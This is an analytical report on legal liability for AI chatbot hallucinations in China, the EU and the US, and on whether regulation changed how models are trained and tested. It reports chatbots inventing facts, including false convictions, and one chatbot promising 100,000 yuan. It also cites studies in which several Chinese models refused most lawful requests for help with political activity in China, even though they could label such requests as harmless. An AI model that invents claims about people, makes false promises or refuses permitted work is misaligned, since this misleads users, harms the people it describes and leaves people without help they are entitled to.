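In June 2025, in a real case similar to the earlier hypothetical, a Chinese user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and its answer described a campus that the university doesn't have. Liang corrected it, but the next answers repeated the claim and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot's reply admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to 浙江法制报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026). The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed.

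The court held that a chatbot has no legal personality and so cannot make a promise of its own. The promise was not the company's either, because the company had not used the chatbot to communicate such an offer and had never indicated that the chatbot's output would bind it. The court also thought that users could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

This reasoning would be less help to a company that uses a chatbot to state its own prices or refund terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

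Liang also argued that the false information itself had harmed him. Here the court had to choose between fault liability and strict liability. It classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, which ruled out strict product liability, and gave four reasons for requiring fault:

- a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard to inspect it against;
- the information it generates is not normally highly dangerous;
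- the provider can't sufficiently foresee or control individual answers;
- strict liability could hold back the industry.

The court set out three duties to decide whether the provider was at fault. The table combines the newspaper's account with an English one by two King & Wood Mallesons lawyers, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (CTILS, 2026).

| Duty | What the court expected | What the provider had done |
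|---|---|---|
| Prevent illegal content | Strict review | Not in dispute, since a false campus is not illegal content |
| Warn users | Prominent notices, plus a warning at the right moment when a question affects someone's safety or property | Notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen |
| Make answers reliable | Measures that are standard in the industry, so that reliability reaches the market average | Retrieval and other safeguards |

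Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, describes the duty to keep out prohibited content as a duty of result and the duty concerning accuracy as a duty of conduct. A provider is therefore at fault as soon as its model generates prohibited content, but it breaks the law over a factual error, such as a wrong date or campus, only if it neglected the usual precautions.

The court also counted the model's completed filing and security assessment in the provider's favour. That seems generous, because the assessment of accuracy relies mainly on the provider's documents. The provider's use of retrieval is better evidence of care, though it evidently did not prevent this error. Neither account mentions an error rate for the chatbot. Under a standard based on the market average, a provider could meet its duty with a high error rate if its competitors did no better, but it would have to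 improve as they did.

Liang would probably have lost even if the provider had been careless. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent time and money checking the information, but he offered no evidence of either loss. The court also found that the false answer had not materially influenced his decision about where to apply. He had found the correct information during the same conversation. Users can easily prove an error they have caught, but they have probably lost little from it. If they never notice the error, they may miss a real opportunity without knowing why.

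### The Chinese lawyer and the invented conviction

The false conviction in the hypothetical also has a real counterpart. In September 2024, Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for his own name on Baidu. The AI answer included a false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Li sent Baidu a formal letter and complained through two hotlines, but the core falsehoods never fully disappeared, according to 法治网's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026).

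Baidu argued that hallucinations are unforeseeable and that the provider of a neutral technology should not be held responsible for them. It lost after two rounds of litigation. According to 中财网, the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court reasoned that Baidu's system had actively combined and processed information and displayed the result to the public. This made Baidu the producer and publisher of the answer, with a greater duty to review it.

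Li had asked for 150,000 yuan in lost earnings, damages for distress, and an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months. The court refused compensation because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken some corrective steps. The second reason is understandable, but the first hardly addresses the harm to Li, because a lawyer who is falsely said to have a conviction can lose clients however new the technology is.

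The two Chinese rulings are more consistent than their outcomes suggest. Li sued for harm to his reputation, which the Civil Code protects directly. Liang claimed only a financial loss, so he had to show that the provider had breached a duty of care.

### The Supreme People's Court's notice rule

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court issued guidance on such disputes, *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026) (Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence). Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinions don't create new law but carry significant practical authority because they guide every court in applying existing law.

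Article 3 makes liability depend on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. To assess fault, judges should consider what the AI was used for, how autonomous and transparent it was, how much harm it could do, what the company did to prevent that harm, and what was technically possible. A provider that skipped an available safeguard will therefore find it harder to defend itself than one that faced an unsolved technical problem.

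Article 7 adds a notice-and-action rule for AI output that harms a person's reputation, privacy or similar rights. Once the person notifies the provider, the provider must promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping its model from generating the content, or it is liable for the resulting harm. The notice must include initial evidence and the person's real identity.

The rule adapts an older one for online platforms, under which a complaint normally has to identify the offending page. Sun (2026), in *规则转译*, points out that this makes little sense for a chatbot, because the false statement doesn't exist anywhere until the model generates it. A valid notice to an AI provider therefore needs no web address. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, told reporters that providers don't have to screen every answer in advance because they can't predict what users will type and there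 are too many answers to check (央视新闻, *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？*, 2026). Once providers receive a notice, however, they know what to look for.

The rule gives providers considerable but incomplete protection against claims for harm that occurs before a notice arrives. According to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), courts may still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a platform liable if it knew or should have known of a violation and did nothing. A provider whose own tests had shown its model accusing a particular politician of bribery would therefore risk liability if it waited for the politician to complain.

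A victim can ask for an injunction under Article 8 without waiting for a full trial. The court can order the provider to act quickly if delay would cause harm that is hard to repair, as 中国青年报's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) explains.

Proving fault remains difficult because the provider holds the model's logs and test results. Sun notes that a court can order a company to produce them, and can accept the other side's account if the company refuses without good reason. *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information* (Zhu, 2026) would go further and presume fault when a company that processes personal information causes the harm, so the provider would have to show that it had been careful. The opinions leave some room for this because they preserve any presumption of fault already in a statute.

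Zhu also proposes that the provider and the user should both contribute to the victim's compensation when nobody can tell which of them caused a false statement. He draws an analogy with a Civil Code rule about objects that fall from buildings. Sharing the compensation would help victims, but it could make a provider pay for a user's deliberate trick. Under the opinions, a user who maliciously prompts a model into generating unlawful content is liable for the harm, and the provider becomes liable too if it ignores a notice.

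### People who publish a chatbot's answer

Chinese courts have made people pay for publishing AI-generated falsehoods more readily than they have made providers pay for generating them. In a case that the Beijing Internet Court described in March 2026, a man used AI to write a video script about a live-streamer who had died. The script claimed that the streamer's team had pushed him to keep working against medical advice, and his management agency sued.

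The defendant showed that the AI had drawn on several online articles, but the court held that he should have checked the claims before publishing them. It ordered him to apologize and pay some compensation, according to 财经网's *AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026). In another case, a court in Hangzhou's Binjiang district ordered a blogger to pay 30,000 yuan for an AI-written article that invented a link between two companies, 中财网 reports.

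These outcomes follow from the fault rule. A person who publishes one article can realistically check it, but a provider can't check millions of answers. The same reasoning applies to a deployer, such as a news website that publishes AI summaries under its own name.

### Google's own words in Munich

On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court treated AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results, as Google's own statements (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The claimants were a publishing house with 12 imprints and one of its subsidiaries.

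In January 2026 someone searched for the publisher's name together with "Betrugsmasche" (fraud scheme), a term Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps, and advised readers what to do. The system had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention either claimant.

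The publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they completed. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview. The texts later changed, but Google did not give the publishers a binding promise that the accusations would not return.

German courts have traditionally held search engine operators that merely link to other people's pages liable only after they learn of an obvious violation, because checking every page would make search engines unworkable. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews because Google's system had written an answer in its own words and structure, and had made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court added that people can use the internet perfectly well without the summaries.

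It also went further than the autocomplete ruling that Wachter and colleagues consider the most promising European precedent. That ruling concerned suggested searches rather than answers like those in the overview.

The Hangzhou court cited a provider's lack of control over individual answers as a reason for leniency. The Munich court instead emphasised that only Google controls the algorithms. Both descriptions are accurate. A provider can't foresee each answer, but it decides whether to offer answers and what checks to run before showing them. Google could, for example, compare a summary with the pages it cites.

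Google argued that users could follow the links and check for themselves. The court replied that a statement doesn't become lawful because a reader could disprove it with more research. German law applies this principle to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The overview made sense on its own and gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also thought the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link.

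Other evidence supports the court. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi, which found that AI Overviews were right 91% of the time, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. A user who opened every link would often have been unable to confirm a true statement, let alone identify a false one.

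The judges left open whether Google should have to check a statement only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained twice. They rejected a duty limited to obvious violations because it would leave victims with nobody to sue. The linked websites had never made the accusations, and under that limit Google could ignore any complaint that required some investigation. The Chinese notice rule would probably have led to a similar result on these facts, at least if the publishers' notice had contained enough evidence.

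The ruling doesn't show how much such a falsehood costs a provider, because the publishers asked for an interim injunction rather than damages. German law doesn't require fault for such an injunction, but a claim for damages would usually require at least negligence. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, but any fine would go to the state. The GDPR didn't help the publishers because it protects only natural persons. A living individual could combine a claim like theirs with a data protection complaint.

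### The appeal and other German rulings

In June 2026 Google told The Decoder that it was reviewing the ruling, which was not yet final. Neither The Decoder nor PPC Land, which also covered the case that month, reported an appeal. An appeal in the interim proceedings could go only as far as Munich's higher regional court, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice doesn't hear such appeals.

That court may take up the issue through another case. On 12 May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar responsibility for AI statements on unfair competition law and gave permission to appeal, according to Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

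| Court and date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | AI Overview about a medical procedure, challenged by surgeons | Liability possible in principle, but claim rejected |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Chatbot's invented statement | Court applied personality rights to the output |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | AI statements under unfair competition law | Duty recognised; appeal to the Federal Court of Justice permitted |
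| Munich, 28 May 2026 | AI Overviews that accused two publishers of fraud | Injunction against Google |

Vetrugno sees these rulings as converging. The courts do agree that a provider can be responsible for what its system writes, but the claimant still has to show that the answer was wrong. PPC Land reports that the Frankfurt surgeons' claim failed because the court considered the overview accurate when read as a whole.

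Days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) decided a dispute over AI answers about imitation perfumes. The case concerned trade marks and competition, so it has less bearing on false statements about people. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the two decisions as part of an emerging debate.

### Product liability for software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will give people injured by faulty software a better chance of compensation. It imposes strict liability for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still applies to older products, though one that is substantially modified later can count as new.

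The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud services. The Hangzhou court's distinction between a service and a product would therefore not protect a chatbot provider in the EU. The manufacturer of the finished product can be liable, and so can the manufacturer of a defective component, such as the model inside a medical app. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

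The directive covers only certain kinds of harm:

- death and physical injury;
- medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes;
- loss or corruption of data, except data used for professional purposes.

Purely financial loss and damage to reputation are not on this list. A school-leaver who misses a deadline because of an invented campus would not be compensated under the directive. Neither would a neighbour falsely described as a fraudster, unless the accusation caused a medically recognised illness.

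Whether a false answer counts as a defect is less clear. Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

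A provider could argue that a wrong dose from a chatbot is information too. The injured person could reply that a newspaper carries text somebody has written, whereas the software's function is to produce the answer. The injured person's argument seems better when the product is an app sold to calculate medicine doses, since an app that calculates them wrongly is unsafe in the ordinary sense, but this is less certain for a general chatbot. No court has yet decided the question under the new directive.

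Even then, a single wrong answer might not make the product defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it and who its users are. Parents can be expected to ask chatbots about medicine, so a provider can't defend itself just by saying that it intended the chatbot for other tasks. But a clear warning next to a medical answer may lower the safety that users can reasonably expect.

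A company cannot exclude its liability under the directive by contract, including through a disclaimer in its terms of use. It can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. Providers will struggle to use this defence for hallucination because they have warned users about the problem for years.

Claimants also get help proving their case. A court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm, which could include the AI Act's accuracy rule once it applies to medical devices. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the claimant may need to show only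 that this is likely.

### Fault in American defamation law

The US has no national rule on liability for AI output. As Zhao notes, courts mostly apply existing state law case by case. For false statements about people, they apply state defamation law within limits set by the Supreme Court.

A claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else. A private person must also prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

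Actual malice is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its provider usually doesn't know about a particular answer until somebody complains. A court would have to look at what people in the company knew, since a model's statistical confidence is not knowledge in the legal sense. American law has no formal notice rule for AI like China's, but a complaint may serve a similar purpose. A company that leaves an accusation in place after receiving proof that it is false will find it harder to deny recklessness.

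Such a claim failed on several grounds in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights organisation. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, the summary was accurate. When he then supplied only a link, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open it, but later invented a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the organisation. The journalist soon established that this was false and did not publish it.

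A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, on several grounds:

- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the text as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, its statement about the link and his own knowledge of the case.
- Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and he did not identify a step that a reasonable company would have taken and OpenAI had not.
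- As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, and he could not.
- He had suffered no harm and could not recover damages.

The Georgia court's reasoning on negligence resembles the Hangzhou court's. Both accepted warnings and general efforts to improve accuracy as evidence of care, and neither treated a false answer as proof of carelessness. But the Georgia claim was unusually weak, because the only reader had good reason to doubt the text and didn't believe it. The decision also came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

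### The Wolf River and Starbuck lawsuits

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim that somebody believed the false answer. It sued Google in March 2025 over false AI-generated statements that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading the statements. If it can prove this, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters and Liang lacked. If the court treats it as a private claimant, it will need to prove negligence but not actual malice.

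Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for $15 million in October 2025 over false accusations that its AI models had generated about him. He is well known, so he will probably have to prove actual malice. He says he complained to Google repeatedly, which could help him show that the company knew about the problem. Google has asked the court to dismiss the case.

PPC Land mentioned both lawsuits in June 2026 but reported no judgment or settlement in either. Starbuck had settled a similar dispute with Meta in August 2025 and agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. Settlements may compensate claimants, but they don't resolve the legal questions for anyone else.

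### Whether Section 230 protects chatbots

An American provider may have a defence that would end a case before the court considers fault. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. If a user posts a defamatory comment on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Meta.

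The protection doesn't extend to content that the service is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing. To decide whether it is, many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. A chatbot has a plausible claim to protection when it quotes a defamatory web page word for word, but a poor one when it invents a conviction, because no other person supplied the false part.

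Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose a newspaper reports that police questioned a man about a fraud, and a chatbot's summary states that he committed it. The provider could argue that the facts came from the newspaper, and the man could reply that the only defamatory part came from the summary. The Munich court made a similar point when it observed that Google's overview contained claims found in none of its sources.

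In 2023, during a Supreme Court hearing on another case, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content could go beyond selecting other people's material and so fall outside Section 230. His remark was not a ruling, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether Section 230 covers the text that a chatbot generates. The Georgia court decided *Walters* without relying on the statute. A provider would be unwise to depend on Section 230 for plainly invented statements.

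### American claims for physical injury

A wrong medicine dose would raise questions of negligence and product liability under state law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, because product liability law covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book. It also found that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

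A chatbot provider would probably cite this case, but unlike a publisher, it designs the system that produces the advice. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of the chatbot app to continue, but not claims about the ideas it expressed. A claimant injured by a wrong dose would therefore do better to criticise the lack of a dose check than the sentence containing the error. Zhao reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in the design of Instagram, which suggests that juries are willing to judge how companies build software.

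### The three false answers in court

Suppose the school-leaver, the neighbour and the parent from the hypothetical all want compensation. The chatbot displays the usual warning at the bottom of the screen that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

| False answer | System | Likely legal route | Must the claimant prove fault? | Does the disclaimer protect the provider? |
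|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | China | Claim for financial loss | Yes | Largely, if the provider also took standard accuracy measures |
| Campus | EU | Contract or other national civil law | Usually | Often, because it makes reliance harder to justify |
| Campus | US | Negligent misrepresentation or contract | Yes for negligence | Often, for the same reason |
| Crime | China | Claim for harm to reputation | Yes, but ignoring a valid notice can be enough | Not after a valid notice |
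| Crime | EU | National defamation law; GDPR | In Germany, for damages but not for an order to stop | Little, on the Munich court's reasoning |
| Crime | US | State defamation law | Yes; actual malice if the person is a public figure | Sometimes, as in *Walters* |
| Dose | China | Claim for injury | Yes, with a higher duty of care for medical services | Only partly, and a general notice may not be enough |
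| Dose | EU | Product liability, if the answer counts as a defect; national negligence law | Not for product liability | Only partly; it can't exclude product liability |
| Dose | US | State negligence or product liability law | Depends on the claim | Only partly; a court may find it too vague |

The school-leaver has the weakest claim in all three jurisdictions, because the answer was easy to check on the university's website and a missed application is hard to value in money. Under German law, someone who merely gives advice is not liable for the consequences unless a contract, a tort or another statute makes them liable. A paying subscriber might have a contract claim, but one wrong answer would rarely prove that the whole service was defective.

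The disclaimer works less well against the neighbour because he never saw it or chose to use the chatbot. People may also think worse of him even if they know that the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes. In the US, the disclaimer can still defeat his claim, because the court asks how a reasonable reader would have understood the statement. That defence would be much weaker if a landlord believed the accusation and refused to rent him a flat. In China and Germany, the provider's response to his complaint matters more than the disclaimer.

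The child who received the wrong dose didn't see the warning either. A parent may also give a general notice less weight than an answer that states an exact dose without any sign of doubt. The Hangzhou court expected warnings on questions of personal safety to appear at the right time and place, so a notice on the welcome page would probably not be enough. Sun adds that medical use raises the duty of care in China without replacing fault liability. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons consider it an open question which extra safeguards a provider would need if a hallucination caused serious injury. A provider that detects a question about a child's medicine could show the warning beside the dose, or decline to give a dose and refer the parent to a pharmacist.

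The parent's own conduct could reduce the compensation in all three systems. A parent who ignored a different dose printed on the packet would share some of the blame. If a hospital gave the wrong dose after consulting the chatbot, the family would probably sue the hospital first, because its staff had a professional duty to check it. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the provider, but their contract might limit the amount.

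## Judging whether the rules changed how models are trained and tested

Developers have changed their products under legal pressure, but few of the documented changes make answers more accurate. Chinese companies filter training data and tune models mainly to pass checks on political content. European regulators have obtained privacy controls, warnings and one promise to reduce hallucinations. American settlements have mostly changed what companies may advertise.

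### What would count as evidence

A change in training data, tuning, testing or retrieval is evidence of a rule's effect if it comes after the rule, matches what the rule requires, and has no obvious commercial explanation. A developer's statement that it cares about accuracy proves little, because the developer would probably say so without any law.

Commercial pressure is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because customers want accurate answers whether or not the law requires them. The best net scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly, but the highest belongs to a model from Google, which is based in the United States, where there is no general accuracy rule for chatbots. Google also has to comply with the GDPR in Europe, so that law may have contributed to the improvement, but competition is the simpler explanation.

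Timing can also mislead, because a provider that adds web search a month after receiving a regulator's letter may have been planning the feature for a year. A budget or an internal test plan could show whether the letter prompted the change, but outsiders rarely see such records. They can instead look for differences within a single model. If its behaviour changes only on the subjects a rule covers, or only in the product the rule applies to, general technical progress is an unlikely cause.

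### What each rule rewards

Suppose a chatbot's wrong medical answers injure 1,000 people a year, and each loses €20,000. If one in 20 brings a claim, paying every claim would cost the provider €1 million a year. Its engineers could halve the number of errors for €400,000 a year.

| Rule | Yearly payments now | Payments with half the errors | Saving | Worth €400,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | €500,000 | Yes |
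| Fault liability, and the provider already matches industry practice | €0 | €0 | €0 | No |
| A warning defeats nine in ten claims | €100,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 | No |

In this case, the improvement pays for itself only under strict liability. If the improvement cost €2 million, the provider would do better to keep paying claims, or to make its chatbot decline all medical questions, which would also deprive users of correct answers. The incentive to improve is also weaker because few people claim. If all 1,000 people claimed, halving the errors would save €10 million, and even the €2 million improvement would be worthwhile.

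A fault standard based on the market average, like the one the Hangzhou court used, pushes the worst providers to improve but gives the best ones no legal reason to do so. Because the court accepted the use of retrieval as proof of care, providers have a legal reason to install it but less reason to check how well it works.

Rules on political content create a different incentive. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a theory that companies block more than the law requires when they risk punishment mainly for blocking too little. China's limit on refusals counters this incentive, but only for the questions in the test bank. A provider that follows these incentives would block a lot of political content and make little extra effort to get dates right.

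### Work that Chinese companies do for the assessment

Interviews with staff at Chinese AI companies suggest that the assessment affects the models as well as the paperwork. Euronews (2024), citing interviews by the Financial Times, reported that one company failed at first without learning exactly why and passed after "guessing and adjusting". According to a longer extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, a special team from the regulator audited the company in its conference room. An employee said staff had to ask other companies for advice and the process took months.

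Engineers told the newspaper that they remove problematic information from the training data and then build a database of sensitive words. These are anonymous accounts from a few companies, but the regulator has publicly described similar changes.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the Chinese regulator's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign. The regulator said that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages, and that companies including 360 and DeepInsight Technology had improved the models they use to block politically sensitive and pornographic content. The BaiChuan case is unusually direct evidence of enforcement changing training data, although the regulator had an interest in presenting its campaign as a success. None of the quoted changes concerns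 ordinary factual errors.

The filing requirement has also created a market for help with filing. A reporter for ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* posed as a member of a student start-up and contacted sellers on the shopping site Taobao, who quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan for help with a generative AI filing. One offered to write the documents in 15 working days while the customer optimised the model, with a full refund if the application failed.

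Such a service can produce a successful filing without making the model more accurate. Larger companies sell more substantial work. RealAI offers adversarial testing and monitoring after launch, and BotSmart tests "ideological alignment", partly by using its own model to evaluate others. Some Chinese cities require a filing for subsidies, so a company may apply for the money as well as for market access. ChinaTalk finds that regulators have so far focused narrowly on political and social content.

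Researchers have also built tests around the official list of risks. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) took its risk categories from a February 2024 technical document and used them to test ten Chinese models. CSET notes that the drafters of the current standard worked from the same document. Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute published another question set that year. The rules have therefore influenced how researchers test models, but tests based on the list give accuracy as little weight as the list does.

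### Measured effects of political tuning

To isolate the effect of mentioning China, Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when they concerned China, 24% when they concerned a foreign democracy and 28.5% when the place was fictional. Four American models refused 23%, 0% and 0.3%, respectively.

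In one example, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it referred the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify such requests, the three that completed the task correctly labelled 95% as involving no mobilisation. The models could make the distinction but often refused anyway, as one would expect if their developers were cautious. The experiment can't show whether regulation, training data or general safety tuning caused these refusals.

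When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between Chinese and foreign settings shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models gave evasive answers more often. Evasive answers made up 23% of their political replies in Chinese and 2% in English, and a test that counts only outright refusals would miss them.

Political tuning may also make a model less accurate. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. Between about 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the others. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

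The inaccuracy figures also include answers that avoided or disputed the question, so they are not hallucination rates. But the Liu Xiaobo example is plainly false, and the political-content rules would give a provider little reason to correct it.

Two further results suggest that regulation played a role. The difference in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain the larger gap on sensitive ones. ChatGLM refused least often of the Chinese models, and it was based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. But it also came from an academic project, which may have made it less restrictive. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the differences.

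*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a newer comparison, found a similar pattern in some models. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. Western news media and human rights organisations had reported such claims, so the refusals evidently did not depend on whether the claims were true. Claude Opus 5 complied with more of the China-critical requests (83%) than the harmless ones (70%). Compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points in ten of the 19 models.

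DeepSeek reported that safety training lowered its R1 model's score on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy. In its 2025 paper on R1, the company said the model scored 63.7% but could have scored over 70% without that training, which made it refuse some of the questions. DeepSeek didn't attribute the training to Chinese regulation in the paper.

A model's good score on a test of China's content rules doesn't prove that the rules shaped the model. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with 2,303 questions in Chinese. Claude 4.5 gave compliant answers 98.3% of the time and Qwen3 98.0%. Five of the 11 non-Chinese models met the threshold. The Chinese models' lead was largest on the constitution and socialist core values, and much smaller on commercial violations. Outside ideological subjects, ordinary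 safety training therefore seems to produce much of what the rules require.

### What OpenAI changed after Italy's order

OpenAI had a strong reason to act after Italy restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, because it couldn't resume the service there until it met the authority's conditions. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set a deadline of 30 April for most of them. One condition required OpenAI to let people have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. The authority did not set a maximum error rate or require OpenAI to retrain its model.

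| Change by OpenAI | What it affected | Connection with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice before registration | What users knew about data processing | Indirect |
| Opt-out from training | Which conversations OpenAI could use for future models | None, since users could withdraw true and false statements alike |
| Age checks | Who could use the service | None |
| Mechanism for erasing information that people considered inaccurate | Statements about the person who complained | Direct, but only after a complaint |

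Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists the erasure mechanism among the changes OpenAI announced. Cross-Border Data Forum argues that regulators forced changes that would not have happened voluntarily, even though a court later annulled the Italian fine. The argument is convincing for these changes, because OpenAI made them within weeks and they closely matched the authority's demands.

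The evidence that Italy changed how OpenAI trained its models for accuracy is weaker. According to Chiara, OpenAI told the authority that it had tried to remove inaccurate information during training, taught its models to refuse requests for sensitive information about individuals, and let users report errors. OpenAI may have started some of this work before the order. Teaching a model to refuse also protects privacy whether or not the answer would have been true.

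Meta is a clearer example of regulators changing training in Europe. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish authority, it paused plans to train models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in the EU. It resumed in May 2025 with better ways for users to object, measures to remove identifying details and filters on the output. Meta wanted more data and had no obvious commercial reason to wait almost a year. But the dispute was about whether Meta could use the posts, not about the accuracy of its models' answers.

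### Names that ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write certain names, including David Mayer, Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. A report reproduced by the AI Incident Database attributed this to a filter OpenAI had placed between the model and the user. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that developers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface did not have the problem. OpenAI had evidently changed the ChatGPT apps without removing the names from its models.

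Legal complaints probably explain some of the filters. Hood, an Australian mayor, complained in 2023 about false statements from ChatGPT. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, described using the GDPR to request deletion of his data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. But Turley told 404 Media, in *Not Just David Mayer*, that he had never sued OpenAI and the company had never contacted him. OpenAI may have blocked his name as a precaution after other reports of false statements, or for an unrelated reason.

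Whatever the reason for each name, such a filter does nothing for the next person about whom the model invents something.

### Italy's agreements on hallucination warnings

Italy's competition authority has dealt with hallucinations more directly than the country's data protection authority. It investigated DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI over whether they warned users clearly enough about hallucinations. In April 2026 it announced that it had accepted commitments from all three without finding that any had broken the law (Italian Competition Authority, 2026).

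Italy's competition authority relied on consumer law. It treated choosing a chatbot as a commercial decision even if the service is free, as PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) explains. Leaving out a clear warning could therefore be an unfair commercial practice. Italy's communications regulator thought the Digital Services Act applied instead, but the authority rejected this view.

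The visible changes are warnings. DeepSeek had shown a general notice, not translated into Italian, that its answers were "for reference only". It agreed to place a permanent Italian banner below the chat box and another on the registration page, and to add warnings inside answers to medical, legal and financial questions. Mistral agreed to a similar banner, links to its terms in six places and an Italian version of its website. The regulator almost certainly caused these changes, because they match the investigation so closely.

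DeepSeek also promised technical work to reduce hallucinations:

- filtering low-quality material out of the data before training;
- further training with specialised questions and answers, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better responses;
- giving the model live access to outside information and prioritising authoritative sources.

The DeepSeek agreement is the most direct public link between a regulator and training against hallucination in the three jurisdictions, but its effect is uncertain. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports that DeepSeek had defended itself by saying it was already improving its training data and using retrieval, so the agreement may have turned existing work into a legal commitment.

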